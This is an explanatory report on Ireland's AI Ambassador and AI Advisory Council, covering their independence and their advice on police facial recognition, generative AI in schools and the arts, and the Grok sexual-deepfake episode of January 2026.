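# Ireland's AI Advisory Council and AI Ambassador

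## What are the AI Ambassador and the AI Advisory Council, and how independent are they?

The Irish government has sought outside expertise on artificial intelligence (AI) through an AI Ambassador and an AI Advisory Council. The AI Ambassador was Patricia Scanlon, an engineer and the founder of a speech-recognition company, whom the government appointed in May 2022 to talk to the public and to businesses about AI. The AI Advisory Council began in January 2024 as a panel of fourteen experts, chaired by Scanlon, to advise ministers on AI policy. Both the ambassador and the council members were unpaid. Ministers did not have to follow the council's recommendations.

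The AI Ambassador and the AI Advisory Council both fall under the Department of Enterprise (the Department), which is responsible for AI policy in Ireland and whose full name has changed over the period. The government launched the country's first national AI strategy, *AI – Here for Good* (the 2021 strategy), in July 2021, as the national broadcaster RTÉ reported. The Department created both under the strategy's first strand, which aims for strong public trust in AI as a force for good in society. This origin is relevant to their independence because they inherited parts of two different tasks, persuading people to trust AI and finding out whether that trust is warranted.

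The legal background is the EU AI Act, which bans some AI practices outright (Article 5) and puts duties on those who build or use AI in high-risk fields. The junior minister Dara Calleary told the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, that the Act is meant to protect fundamental rights and users' safety, and to encourage investment by building trust (Oireachtas, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

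### The AI Ambassador

The post of AI Ambassador predates the AI Advisory Council. In an open call on 26 October 2021, the Department of Enterprise (2021) asked for experience of leading the adoption of AI in business and of public speaking and media work. It listed youth engagement as desirable. Neither the essential nor the desirable criteria included law, ethics or social science. Under the Department's *AI Ambassador Terms of Reference*, the Ambassador would use events such as Science Week to reach the public and might represent Ireland abroad.

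Scanlon fitted the description well. She holds a PhD, had worked at Bell Labs and IBM, and had founded SoapBox Labs, which makes voice technology for children. In the Department of Enterprise's *Minister Troy appoints Ireland’s first Artificial Intelligence Ambassador*, the junior minister Robert Troy hoped she would "demystify" AI for people and for small firms that were wary of it. Her brief was to lead a "national conversation" on the role of AI in people's lives, emphasising an ethical approach and adoption by enterprise. A year later, the Department of Enterprise (2023) described her more bluntly as "a champion of AI as a positive force for the economy and society".

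The Department of Enterprise's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ambassador Report on first year of activity* lists twenty engagements between May 2022 and May 2023 and thirteen media items, from a keynote at a health-service forum to an appearance on Ryan Tubridy's radio show. In October 2022 she ran a workshop at the National Youth Assembly on AI, where young people drew up recommendations for the government. In March 2023 she joined a roundtable with technology executives in San Francisco. In April she went to Paris to meet officials of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. Both organisations write international recommendations on AI ethics.

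Besides publicity work, Scanlon sat on the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum, a business advisory group, and on the working group that was drafting guidelines for AI in the public service. She also gave the Department regular policy updates. The report records her activities but includes no survey or other measure of public trust, which Strand 1 was meant to change.

Her opinions were less promotional than the job description. In *‘I’m a realist’* (2024), an Irish Times interview from the month after the Advisory Council first met, she argued that "anything that powerful needs to be regulated". She cited social media, where companies had asked for trust and the harm to teenage girls' mental health became clear only afterwards. She rejected the objection that regulation stifles innovation, saying that medicine and finance are heavily regulated and still innovate. She considered the EU AI Act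 a good starting point that would have to change with the technology.

She blamed bias on careless developers, explaining that a system makes more errors when its training data includes too many or too few people from some group. This mattered in practice at SoapBox Labs, where a classroom tool that failed on certain accents would have put children with those accents at a disadvantage. She also suggested that a carefully built system could judge a CV objectively by leaving out the applicant's address and gender. That is harder than it sounds, because a school or sports club on the CV can reveal much of what the address would have.

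She declined to forecast AI's effect on jobs. She did not accept the argument that AI must create new work because earlier technologies did, and she wanted a realistic analysis of who could retrain and for what.

The post's end date is less clear than it should be. The Department wrote in the first-year report that Scanlon would continue for a "second and final year until May 2024". But after November 2024, her biography in the Department of Enterprise's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council* still described her as Ambassador "since 2022", and her colleague's law firm still used the title in its account of a parliamentary report of December 2025. The Department later replaced that biography with one on the government's central website that omits the post, and an official page from 2026 describes her as having "previously served".

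The most likely explanation is that the post lapsed in May 2024 as planned and the title stayed in use. The line in the biography repeats, word for word, one that the Department issued in January 2024, before the term ended. Chairing the Advisory Council was also part of the Ambassador's mandate, which would have blurred the two roles. The term may also have been quietly extended. There appears to have been no announcement of an extension or a successor.

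### How the Advisory Council works

The Department advertised for members in the summer of 2023. According to the Department of Enterprise's *Call for Expressions of Interest* (2023), the new body would build on the Ambassador's mandate and act as an "agile sounding board" for the government. It had three functions:

1. to answer specific requests from the government for advice on emerging issues in AI;
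2. to draw up and carry out its own programme of advice on the questions it thought most important;
3. to take part in public communication that would demystify AI and promote trustworthy, ethical and "person-centred" uses of it.

The second function matters most for independence because it lets members raise subjects that no minister has asked about. The Department would supply a secretariat and refund travel, but the "onus" for the content of papers lay with the members, who had to write them and could form sub-groups of two or more to prepare drafts.

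The call provided for at least three formal meetings a year and five to fifteen days' work from each member. For fourteen members, that totals 70 to 210 days a year, or at most about one full-time job, spread across every policy area that AI affects.

That October, Calleary told the Dáil that several hundred people had applied to join the Council. The Department had expected to appoint seven to nine members, including the chair, but Calleary chose fourteen. They first met on 17 January 2024. Their role was to advise individual ministers on request and the government as a whole through the Cabinet Committee on the Economy and Investment, according to the Department of Enterprise's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council will provide independent expert advice to government*, which also lists the original members.

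| Member | Field | Post in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Patricia Scanlon (chair) | Speech recognition | Founder and executive chair, SoapBox Labs |
| Deirdre Ahern | Law | Professor, Trinity College Dublin |
| Abeba Birhane | Cognitive science, AI accountability | Mozilla Foundation; adjunct at Trinity College Dublin |
| Bernard Harbor | Industrial relations, media | Former head of communications at the trade union Fórsa |
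| Stephen Kinsella | Economics | Professor, University of Limerick |
| Susan Leavy | AI ethics, language processing | Assistant professor, University College Dublin |
| Seán Mullaney | AI engineering | Chief technology officer, Algolia (search software) |
| Ronan Murphy | Cybersecurity | Founder, Smarttech247 and GetVisibility |
| Barry O'Sullivan | AI and public policy | Professor; former vice-chair of the European Commission's expert group on AI |
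| Emma Redmond | Privacy law | Associate general counsel, OpenAI |
| Bronagh Riordan | Data and analytics | Head of data and analytics, Primark (retail) |
| Sasha Rubel | Public policy | Head of AI public policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Amazon Web Services |
| Barry Scannell | AI and copyright law | Consultant, William Fry (law firm) |
| Alan Smeaton | Computing | Professor, Dublin City University |

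Seven of the fourteen worked in companies or a law firm, six were academics (counting Birhane), and one came from the trade unions.

In 2024 two places fell vacant, and the Department of Enterprise's *Call for Expressions of Interest Membership of the Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* invited applications from people who knew the economics of AI or had engineered AI in start-ups and small firms. These roughly matched the fields of Kinsella and Mullaney, who were no longer listed as members by November. Three people joined: Sean Blanchfield, head of the AI start-up Jentic; Luca Marchesotti, head of the AI firm Gemmo.ai; and Jonathan Ruane, a lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This brought the total to fifteen and gave members from business and commercial law a majority of one.

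### How independent is it?

The official case for independence is that members sit as private individuals, not as delegates of their employers, and that the Advisory Council is "not a consultative or a representative forum". Calleary told the Dáil that the aim was to gather many perspectives and the most up-to-date expertise. His successor, Niamh Smyth, made much the same point in a February 2025 debate, when she thanked the members as volunteers and experts from law, healthcare, technology and education (Oireachtas, 2025). Because members are unpaid, the government cannot pressure them by threatening to withhold a fee.

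The government holds most of the other powers over the council. A minister picks the members, can add more at will, and decides whether the council continues once its term is up. The council rests on a ministerial decision, not an Act of parliament. The Department that supplies its secretariat also wrote much of the policy the members comment on, and is responsible for encouraging Irish firms to adopt AI. The 2023 call also requires the members' self-directed work to have "due regard" to existing government policies and avoid duplicating them. Read narrowly, this condition only saves effort, but a cautious member could read it as a hint to leave current policy alone.

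Under these arrangements, a member who wanted to press an unwelcome point would do so in their spare time, without their own research staff, and through an office run by the people they were criticising. This does not show that officials pressured anyone.

A separate difficulty is that some members work for firms with money at stake in what Ireland decides. Redmond, who works for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, later became head of OpenAI Ireland while still on the Advisory Council. Rubel works in public policy for Amazon's cloud business. Both know things about the technology and its regulation that few civil servants do, which is the argument for having them.

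The rule that members speak only for themselves is hard to maintain in practice. When Scannell joined, the law firm William Fry said it was "proud to be involved in Ireland's AI Advisory Council", as though the firm held the seat. The same announcement also covered advice to major online platforms on data mining and model training. This is not improper, and the firm's argument that the panel needed a lawyer's view is fair. But the usual remedy for such overlaps is a rule that members declare their interests and step back where those interests conflict. The 2023 call contains no such rule, though a recruitment notice would not necessarily include one, and the formal terms of reference may contain one.

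Scanlon told The Irish Times that she expected differences of opinion among the members. That seems likely on a panel that includes both an OpenAI lawyer and Birhane, who audits AI models and their training data. Disagreement offers some protection against capture by any single company, but less against a blind spot the members share. Although the call had invited applicants from civil society, the membership included one person from the unions and nobody whose listed post was with a consumer, disability or civil liberties group.

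The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, has objected to the Department's double role in relation to the planned AI Office of Ireland, which coordinates the EU AI Act in the country. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI office should be independent* (2025) reports that the group's director, Joe O'Brien, told a parliamentary committee that the office should be independent, with its own budget and commissioner. The government later made it an independent statutory body. The Advisory Council has no comparable status, so the objection applies at least as strongly to it, even if advice matters less than enforcement.

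In its first interim report of December 2025, the Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the government make the Advisory Council permanent, fund it, and ensure that it broadly represents society, according to eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation*. William Fry's *Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence Publishes 85 Recommendations* lists this as one of the 85 and notes that Scannell, by then a partner in the firm, was a member of the Council.

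Making the Advisory Council permanent and funding it would address the weaknesses of its short term and its reliance on volunteers. Making it representative, however, would reverse the 2023 decision that it should consist of experts rather than spokespeople. The council could try to be both expert and representative, but its members would have to decide whether to give their own judgement or convey their constituents' wishes.

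### Does it still exist?

The Department appointed the Advisory Council's first members for "an initial period of two years" and undertook to consider and clarify the Council's future before that period ended in January 2026. The Council was still publishing advice that month.

There is little evidence after that. Shortly before the AI Office of Ireland was due to start work on 2 August 2026, the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, approved the members of its board. In the Department of Enterprise's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board*, he welcomed "two former members" of the Advisory Council, Ahern and Smeaton. That phrase would be accurate whether the whole Council had lapsed or it had continued after those two stepped down to take up their new posts.

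The government does not appear to have officially stated that it has renewed, replaced or wound up the Advisory Council. The council's official web page, the Department of Enterprise's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council*, still mentions an initial two years but not what followed. In October 2026 the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, planned to set up and chair a Cabinet committee on AI, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026). The committee would give ministers a dedicated place to discuss AI, but it is no substitute for a panel of outside experts, and the plan does not settle the Advisory Council's position.

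## What did the Advisory Council say about police use of facial recognition?

In its first advice paper, dated June 2024, the AI Advisory Council recommended that the government not buy or deploy facial recognition for the police until independent experts had tested it in realistic conditions. Two years later the Oireachtas passed a law that lets the police search recorded footage for a person's face and does not require such a test.

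### Why the police wanted it

Facial recognition technology (FRT) is software that compares face images to judge whether they show the same person. In May 2022 the justice minister, Helen McEntee, announced that she would legislate to let An Garda Síochána, the national police, use FRT. She planned to do this by amending a forthcoming bill on body-worn cameras. The Green Party declined to support the amendment, and the government moved the proposal to a separate bill, according to *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill*, a July 2025 briefing from the parliamentary library (McLaughlin, 2025).

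On 14 December 2023, the government published a draft scheme, the outline that a parliamentary committee examines before the full bill. It covered recorded footage but not live cameras, and only for the serious offences on an attached list. A chief superintendent, a senior police officer, would approve each use.

The police wanted facial recognition to help them search large amounts of footage. The Garda Commissioner, Drew Harris, told the Oireachtas justice committee that a major investigation can produce thousands of hours of CCTV, and that software could find every appearance of one person months faster than gardaí (police officers) watching on laptops. He said gardaí would then identify the person "through normal police work", because the force had no database of pictures to search, and that named officers would still make the decisions. Harris complained of a "huge distortion" in the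 public debate, but official documents caused some of the confusion. The draft scheme allowed comparisons with databases, and the force's own submission to the committee listed searching a database of named faces as the last of nine possible uses.

### Two kinds of error

Six members of the AI Advisory Council, led by the law professor Deirdre Ahern, drafted its *Advice to Government* (2024), and the full Council approved it. The paper starts from the two ways facial recognition software fails. In a false negative, the software misses a match between two photos of the same person, often because of bad lighting or a poor camera angle, so an offender may escape. In a false positive, it matches two different people, typically because its training data included too few faces from some group, so an innocent person may come under suspicion.

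The police had cited tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which an algorithm called cloudwalk_mt_007 scored over 99%. The Advisory Council looked instead at the algorithm's false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts as the same person. It applied the rates for two groups to a full Croke Park, the Dublin stadium, which holds 82,300:

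- European men aged 20–35: 82,300 × 0.00012 ≈ 10 false matches
- West African women: 82,300 × 0.00710 ≈ 584 false matches

The calculation assumes that the software compares one face with everybody in the stadium once, and that the whole crowd belongs to one group. If West African women made up one person in a hundred, the same rate would give about six false matches among them, not 584. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match when the score passes a threshold, which the calculation keeps fixed. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

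The totals are therefore an illustration, not a forecast for Irish policing. At that threshold, a false match is about 59 times as likely for the West African women as for the young European men, whatever the size of the crowd.

A headline figure of "99% accurate" hides this difference. At these rates, the software correctly rejects 99.29% of comparisons between different people in the worse-served group and 99.988% in the better-served one, so both are over 99%. The figure may also measure something else, such as how often the software finds the right person when that person is in the database. That would not measure how many wrong people it also finds. If the software finds a wanted person in the stadium, a detective also gets about 10 wrong matches with a crowd from the better-served group and 584 with a crowd from the worse-served one.

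Even these rates are probably better than Gardaí would get in practice. They came from comparing mugshots with each other, taken in good light with a cooperative subject. Gardaí would often have a distant, badly lit or half-hidden face from CCTV or a body-worn camera, and the Advisory Council expected the software to do worse with those.

### Had nobody tested it on the street?

The Advisory Council concluded that "no independent studies" had evaluated FRT in real-world conditions and with material such as bodycam and CCTV footage. This was too sweeping, because the academics Fussey and Murray observed six of the ten live FRT trials that London's Metropolitan Police ran during real operations between 2016 and 2019, according to McLaughlin's briefing. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, also reported on FRT for the Metropolitan and South Wales forces.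 It found that false positives rose at lower match thresholds and affected significantly more Black people than white or Asian people. The choice of threshold can therefore affect fairness as well as the number of errors.

The laboratory's work on retrospective searches, however, did not address the Advisory Council's concern. Test staff took the photographs, apart from some selfies by the volunteers, and generally retook any that were blurred or showed the subject with closed eyes. That was sensible for comparing demographic groups on equal terms, but the laboratory acknowledged that poorer images might not give the same performance. The Advisory Council's claim was much closer to the truth for the use gardaí had in mind, which was searching poor footage after a crime.

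Police say that a person checks every match to catch errors. The Advisory Council doubted that this was enough, citing studies in which the software's suggestion swayed the officer checking it. Checking is also difficult because the software picks faces that resemble the one it is searching for, so the checker mostly sees the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. In the six London trials, officers thought 26 of the system's 46 matches were credible enough to stop someone. They rejected the other 20, so they were not accepting every match, but that does not prove they rejected the right ones.

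### A "not yet", with conditions

The AI Advisory Council recommended that an independent group of Irish AI experts assess the available evaluation methods and decide whether any algorithm was fit for Irish policing. It said the state should not buy or deploy facial recognition technology until a satisfactory independent evaluation was complete.

If the government did legislate, the Advisory Council wanted an Act of parliament to specify what the police could use FRT for and which image databases they could search. It said trained judges, not senior gardaí, should approve its use. The effect on fundamental rights should be assessed before the system was bought and before it was deployed, and independent auditors should check the system periodically. The Council considered ordinary public purchasing rules inadequate because the contract needed to cover matters such as the source of the training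 data and repeated bias tests.

The Advisory Council proposed these conditions for using FRT and did not call for a ban. It accepted that the technology could speed up investigations and help find missing people. It also called a gradual drift towards mass surveillance "a legitimate concern", but most of its detailed argument was about accuracy.

Some opponents think that accuracy is the wrong thing to argue about. Abeba Birhane, who helped to draft the paper, had written in The Irish Times three months earlier that FRT threatened fundamental rights "accurate or not", and that the debate on accuracy obscured this. In June 2022 a group of academics and campaign organisations had asked the minister to drop her planned amendment, both because of the technology's risks and because they thought it premature to legislate before the EU's AI rules arrived. Birhane's objection goes further, and accuracy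 tests cannot answer it. If the harm is that people avoid a protest because the police could later trace everyone who attended, a more accurate system makes that harm worse.

One argument for allowing police to use facial recognition technology (FRT) is that privacy is not an absolute right. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considered a scenario in which police use FRT on CCTV footage after a serious crime, and thought this could be lawful with a clear legal basis, restricted access and manual checks. The Advisory Council set similar conditions but put far more weight on testing.

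### The reply and the new law

The paper first reached the public through the press, when the Irish Times quoted from it in *AI advisory group warns of potential for mass surveillance*. It was officially published in February 2025, eight months after the date on its cover.

The Department of Justice told the newspaper that FRT would save thousands of hours and spare officers the "harrowing work" of going through images of child sexual abuse by hand. It said McEntee had noted the advice and would consider it when drafting the bill, but described the advice as "general in nature" and not specific to the government's proposals. That description is only partly fair, because although the paper does not go through the draft scheme clause by clause, it criticises in detail the test result on which the police relied, and its demand for approval by judges contradicts the scheme.

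By the time the paper was officially published, ministers were planning to go further. The government programme of January 2025 promised FRT for serious crimes and missing persons and, for the first time, live FRT in some cases. The next justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, split the legislation into two bills and published the first in December 2025. The Dáil passed it on 13 May 2026, and President Connolly signed it on 16 July, according to the President of Ireland's *Connolly signs the Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill 2025* (2026). Its provisions take effect on dates the minister sets by order.

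The table compares the advice with the Oireachtas' *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026).

| Advice of June 2024 | Act of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent real-world testing before purchase or use | No such requirement |
| Legal basis and uses in primary legislation | Yes: four permitted purposes, recorded material only |
| Defined image databases | No database of named people; gardaí may search only material obtained in the investigation |
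| Rights impact assessment before purchase and use | A human rights assessment of the draft code of practice, not of the software |
| Approval by trained judges | No approval by a judge for individual searches |
| Detailed rules in secondary legislation, not a code of practice | A code of practice, which a minister brings into force by order after both houses approve it |
| Tailored procurement rules | None |
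| Regular independent audits | A judge reviews the powers and reports at least yearly, with no duty to measure accuracy |
| Express complaints and redress provisions | No new ones |

The Act departs most from the Advisory Council's advice in how it handles errors. It leaves a member of Garda personnel to decide whether a result is "of sufficient reliability" to use. McLaughlin (2025), in *Garda Síochána (Recording Devices) (Amendment) Bill*, a December digest of the published bill, points out that the bill neither defined that phrase nor required the reviewer to be independent of the investigation. When the justice committee asked the Department of Justice to address accuracy and bias, the department responded to both points by saying that the software would only support decisions and that trained staff would review the results. The Council had warned the government not to rely on this safeguard.

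Irish courts may still require some testing. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled against South Wales Police because the force had never satisfied itself that its software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. Both McLaughlin and the Advisory Council cited the case. Irish public bodies have a similar equality duty.

### "Analysis" or "identification"?

The 2023 scheme used the term "biometric identification", but the Oireachtas authorised "biometric analysis", which means finding a person across the images in an investigation without comparing them with a database of named people. This fits what Harris had said he wanted. It also affects whether a judge is needed, because the EU AI Act generally requires a judicial or independent administrative authority to approve retrospective "identification" beforehand or within 48 hours, except for the first identification of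 a suspect.

Critics regard the new term as a way around that rule. In June 2026 a legal expert and civil rights campaigners said the bill "lacks legal clarity" and could conflict with the EU AI Act, according to Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill*. The Gist's *Ireland's Biometric Laundromat*, a newsletter article hostile to the law, calls the new term "a distinction without a difference". It quotes the minister telling the Seanad, the upper house, that the distinction would apply "irrespective of what the AI Act says".

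The minister's answer is weak because an Irish statute cannot settle what an EU term means. The critics' case also has a weakness, because a recital of the EU AI Act exempts Ireland from the approval rule in some areas of police cooperation in which it does not take part. However, O'Callaghan himself told the Dáil in February 2025 that the treaty protocol behind the exemption was not at issue. McLaughlin thought the new term left it unclear which duties would apply.

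A late Seanad amendment widened the powers by letting gardaí use biometric analysis for any criminal offence when they cooperate with a foreign police force. In their own investigations, they may use it only for offences that carry at least five years in prison, for state security or to find missing people. The Gist argues that European forces could send footage to Dublin to avoid seeking approval at home. That is possible, but the Act still requires gardaí to have obtained the material in the course of the relevant investigation, and a court might find that footage sent for this purpose does not qualify.

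Parts of the Act match the Advisory Council's advice, but the advice may not have led to them. The 2023 scheme already required both houses to approve the code of practice. A 2023 law had already tasked a judge with reviewing number-plate cameras, and the justice committee had asked for clarity on databases four months before the date of the Council's paper.

The second bill will raise the database question again. Government of Ireland's *Minister Jim O'Callaghan secures government approval to publish legislation* describes plans for both retrospective and live identification against a database of named people, and the Department of Justice has promised judicial authorisation for live use. Prüm II, an EU regulation on police cooperation, obliges Ireland to create a database of facial images regardless of the bill. A search of a large national database could involve at least as many comparisons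 as the Croke Park example, so differences in false match rates would matter even more than they do under the 2026 Act.

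## What did it say about generative AI in schools, the arts and sexual imagery?

The Advisory Council has also published three papers on generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code from patterns in its training data. Two appeared in February 2025, one on education and one on creative work. The third followed in January 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of women and children. Government leaders accepted its main recommendations four days later. The EU has since banned AI systems that make such images, though France and Spain proposed the ban, with Ireland's support.

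### Education

The AI Advisory Council's *AI and Education* (2025) covers generative AI from primary school to university. Its six drafters, led by the computing professor Alan Smeaton, thought Ireland could not stop the technology but schools and colleges could manage how they used it. Some schools and colleges were banning it while others were building it into lessons, "sometimes within earshot of each other", and some universities left the decision to each lecturer. Students and parents were unsure of the rules.

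The Advisory Council recommended that the government:

1. publish coordinated and consistent guidelines for the different levels of education, and update them quickly as the technology changes;
2. lead the training of teachers in AI literacy, meaning a basic understanding of what AI can and cannot do;
3. make generative AI tools private, secure and free for all teachers and students, with better support for the Irish language;
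4. start a national conversation with teachers, parents, students and technology companies once the guidelines were out, and monitor how students' use of AI affects education.

The language problem was worst for Gaelscoileanna, the schools that teach through Irish, which had to choose between tools that handled Irish badly and no tools at all. The Advisory Council also opposed letting companies train their models on classroom data.

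On cheating, the Advisory Council wrote that detection methods "do not and will not work". A detector is software that estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. The claim about current detectors is a fair warning to anyone who marks essays. If a detector wrongly flagged one honest essay in a hundred, 10,000 honest essays would produce 100 false accusations, and few of those students could easily prove that the work was their own. The Council gave no evidence for its prediction that all future detectors will fail too. It did not need that prediction, because a college should not punish a student on a score alone while detectors still make such mistakes.

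The recommendation on guidelines is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The Advisory Council had set out to solve the problem of conflicting rules, and it wanted guidelines that "harmonise with each other". But it also wanted each school or college to be free to write its own policy, even if the results were "varying or even conflicting".

To reconcile the two, national bodies could agree on principles and let each institution apply them in its own way, as long as it tells students clearly what the rules are. This suits universities, which set and mark their own exams, better than schools, whose pupils compete in the same state exams. If one school lets pupils draft coursework with AI and another forbids it, the pupils are not competing on equal terms.

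The Department of Education issued guidance for schools in late 2025, which partly meets the first recommendation. The Advisory Council cannot take much credit for the decision to write it, because the government had already promised guidelines for teachers in its 2024 refresh of the national strategy.

The influence of the Advisory Council's paper is easier to trace in higher education. O'Sullivan, Lowry and colleagues (2025) wrote a national framework, *Generative AI in Higher Education Teaching & Learning*, for the Higher Education Authority, the state agency for universities and colleges. They cited the paper, said they had paid specific attention to aligning with the Council's work, and thanked three Council members: Smeaton, Susan Leavy and Barry O'Sullivan (not the lead author, James O'Sullivan). The paper was one influence among several, as they also drew on a national consultation,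 a survey of staff and students, and international guidance.

The framework handles consistency better than the Advisory Council did. Under it, each institution would adopt a single policy, with examples for different subjects, rather than follow uniform national rules. Colleges can still differ, but students should no longer get contradictory rules from different lecturers without explanation. On cheating, O'Sullivan and colleagues advised against treating a detector's result as decisive. They proposed that staff be able to question students about their work in person, and that the outcome override the written text.

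| Recommendation of February 2025 | Higher-education framework of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Consistent guidelines, kept up to date | Largely met: shared principles, and a promise of updates |
| Government-led training for teachers | Partly met: institutions should train their own staff |
| Free and private tools, with support for Irish | Partly met: institutions should arrange fair access, protect data and check how tools perform in Irish |
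| National conversation and monitoring | Partly met: staff and students took part in a consultation; the authority may ask institutions for accounts of their progress |

The second and third recommendations were for the government to carry out, but the framework leaves most of that work to the colleges. The legal pressure to train staff has also weakened. In 2025 the Advisory Council could point to the EU AI Act, which obliged organisations using AI to ensure their staff were AI literate. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to require only that they "take measures to support" AI literacy, without having to guarantee any particular level.

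### Creative work

The AI Advisory Council's *The Impact of AI on Ireland's Creative Sector* (2025) is about artists who may have to compete with AI models trained on their own work. It cites an estimate that, under current conditions, generative AI could put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, with losses of €4 billion that year and €10 billion over five years.

The estimate comes from a study commissioned by CISAC, the international federation of societies that collect royalties for creators. These societies would gain if AI companies had to buy licences through them, which was one of the Advisory Council's recommendations. The Council disclosed that CISAC had commissioned the study but did not discuss this interest. The figure may be right, but it is an interested party's projection, not a measurement of income musicians have already lost.

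The Advisory Council's boldest proposal was to reserve copyright for human authors, as EU law generally does, and to create a separate right for AI-generated works that might last only five years. The new right would protect the money and effort put into a work, whether or not anyone had been creative. When a computer generates a work without a human author, Irish law now gives the copyright to whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for it. Ireland took this rule from a British Act of 1988, which was written for much simpler software.

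The Advisory Council argued that this would spare artists from competing with "a flood of free AI-generated works", but that is doubtful. The right might stop a café from playing somebody else's AI-generated song without paying, but the café could generate its own song in a minute. Musicians whose recordings had trained the model would still need a licensing scheme to get paid. The argument for bringing Irish copyright closer to the EU's is stronger.

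A second problem was who may refuse to let AI companies use a work. To train a model, companies copy vast numbers of works and use software to find patterns in them, which copyright law calls text and data mining. Irish law allows this for commercial purposes unless the author has expressly reserved the right or the mining would unduly harm the rightsholder. The EU directive behind the Irish law lets the rightsholder refuse, who is often not the author. If a songwriter has signed her rights over to a publisher, the directive lets the publisher refuse, but the Irish wording refers to the songwriter. The Department was already reviewing this mismatch, and the Advisory Council asked for clear guidance on how to opt out.

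It also favoured collective licensing, in which one organisation licenses many artists' work to AI companies and shares out the money. Under a Spanish draft law of November 2024, the licence would cover artists who had never joined the organisation, unless they opted out. Developers would no longer have to negotiate with thousands of people, but an artist working alone would have to know about the scheme to opt out. The Advisory Council acknowledged this and asked for accessible opt-outs and transparent royalty payments.

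The Advisory Council proposed extending Ireland's pilot of a basic income for artists to support those who lost work to AI. It suggested counting only losses that were measurable and "directly attributable" to generative AI. That would be very hard to prove, because an illustrator who stops getting commissions rarely learns why. The Council also wanted grants and training to help artists use AI, and an EU collection of European works that models could be trained on, so that the models' answers would not all reflect American culture. Artists would contribute voluntarily and be paid.

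To protect people's voices and faces, the Advisory Council recommended safeguards like those that the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA won in 2023, which require a performer's written consent to a digital replica and continue to apply after death unless the performer has waived them. Because a union agreement binds only its parties, the Council also suggested a "personality right" that would protect everyone against unauthorised imitation of their voice, image or persona. In the paper's opening summary, it went further and asked the government to consider a law against creating deepfakes (realistic digital fakes) of people without their consent. The Irish Examiner reported this proposal under the headline *AI advisory council report calls for law to ban 'deepfakes' of people*.

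Abeba Birhane supported several of the paper's "important insights" but did not endorse it in full, and the paper does not give her reasons. Its five drafters included Emma Redmond of OpenAI and their chair, Barry Scannell, whose law firm advises online platforms on data mining. Artists complained that they had no seat on the Advisory Council, and the official list of members confirms this. Among the drafters, Bernard Harbor, who came from a trade union, came closest to representing creative workers. Most of the recommendations still favour artists, which makes it less likely that the AI industry dictated them.

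The EU's 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes has since put a small part of these proposals into law, but it does not protect singers whose cloned voices are used in advertisements.

### Grok and the January 2026 advice

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Within days people were using it to make realistic sexual images of women and girls without their consent, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). The Next Web cites a count of at least 6,700 images over 5 and 6 January. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, from the US National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), gives an estimate of three million in eleven days, including about 23,000 of children. That is about 80 times as many per day, so the two figures probably measure different things.

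The Advisory Council published its advice on 15 January. Irish Legal News' *Ireland told to use EU presidency to push for stronger AI deepfake* notes that the advice did not try to establish what had happened on X. The Council mainly recommended that Ireland use its presidency of the Council of the EU, in the second half of 2026, to seek an amendment to Article 5 of the EU AI Act. The amendment would ban AI practices that let users generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Advisory Council also called for help for victims to report abuse and preserve evidence, a public information campaign, and a standard national classification of online harms with a category for automated abuse.

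The junior minister for AI, Niamh Smyth, met X the next day. X's officials told her that the company had stopped Grok from undressing people in photos. They accepted responsibility for illegal material that spread on X but not for what Grok created, which they attributed to a separate entity. On 19 January the coalition's leaders agreed to accept the Advisory Council's key recommendations, according to The Irish Times' *State’s EU presidency to include work on disabling non-consensual images*.

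### Was Irish law strong enough?

The Advisory Council considered Irish law "sufficiently robust" on sharing intimate images without consent and on producing or sharing child sexual abuse material, according to the Department of Enterprise's *Minister Smyth welcomes advice from AI Advisory Council*. This judgement did not extend to someone who makes a sexual image of an adult and keeps it private.

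| Without consent | Creating the image | Sharing the image |
|---|---|---|
| Of an adult | Unclear | Illegal |
| Of a child (consent is irrelevant) | Illegal | Illegal |

The main law on intimate images of adults is a 2020 Act known as Coco's Law. It provides for up to seven years in prison for distributing or publishing an intimate image without consent and with intent to harm, as the Kildare Nationalist's *Proposed changes to Coco’s Law aim to close AI ‘loophole’* explains. It does not appear to criminalise generating such an image, according to The Irish Times' *‘Concerns remain’ around Grok despite X’s assurances, says Minister* (2026). In The Irish Times' *Ireland should use EU presidency ‘to ban AI tools’* (2026), Smyth nevertheless said that it was "illegal in this country to create these images". For images of adults, that was a stronger claim than her advisers had made. The opposition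 party Sinn Féin thought the law was unclear enough to propose an amendment that would make creation clearly illegal.

The gap mattered less in the Grok case because the system shared images automatically, so a user who created one also published it. The gap matters more with an app that saves the picture only to the user's phone. The February 2025 proposal for a law against creating deepfakes would have covered that case, but the Advisory Council did not repeat the proposal in January 2026 and instead supported an EU-wide ban.

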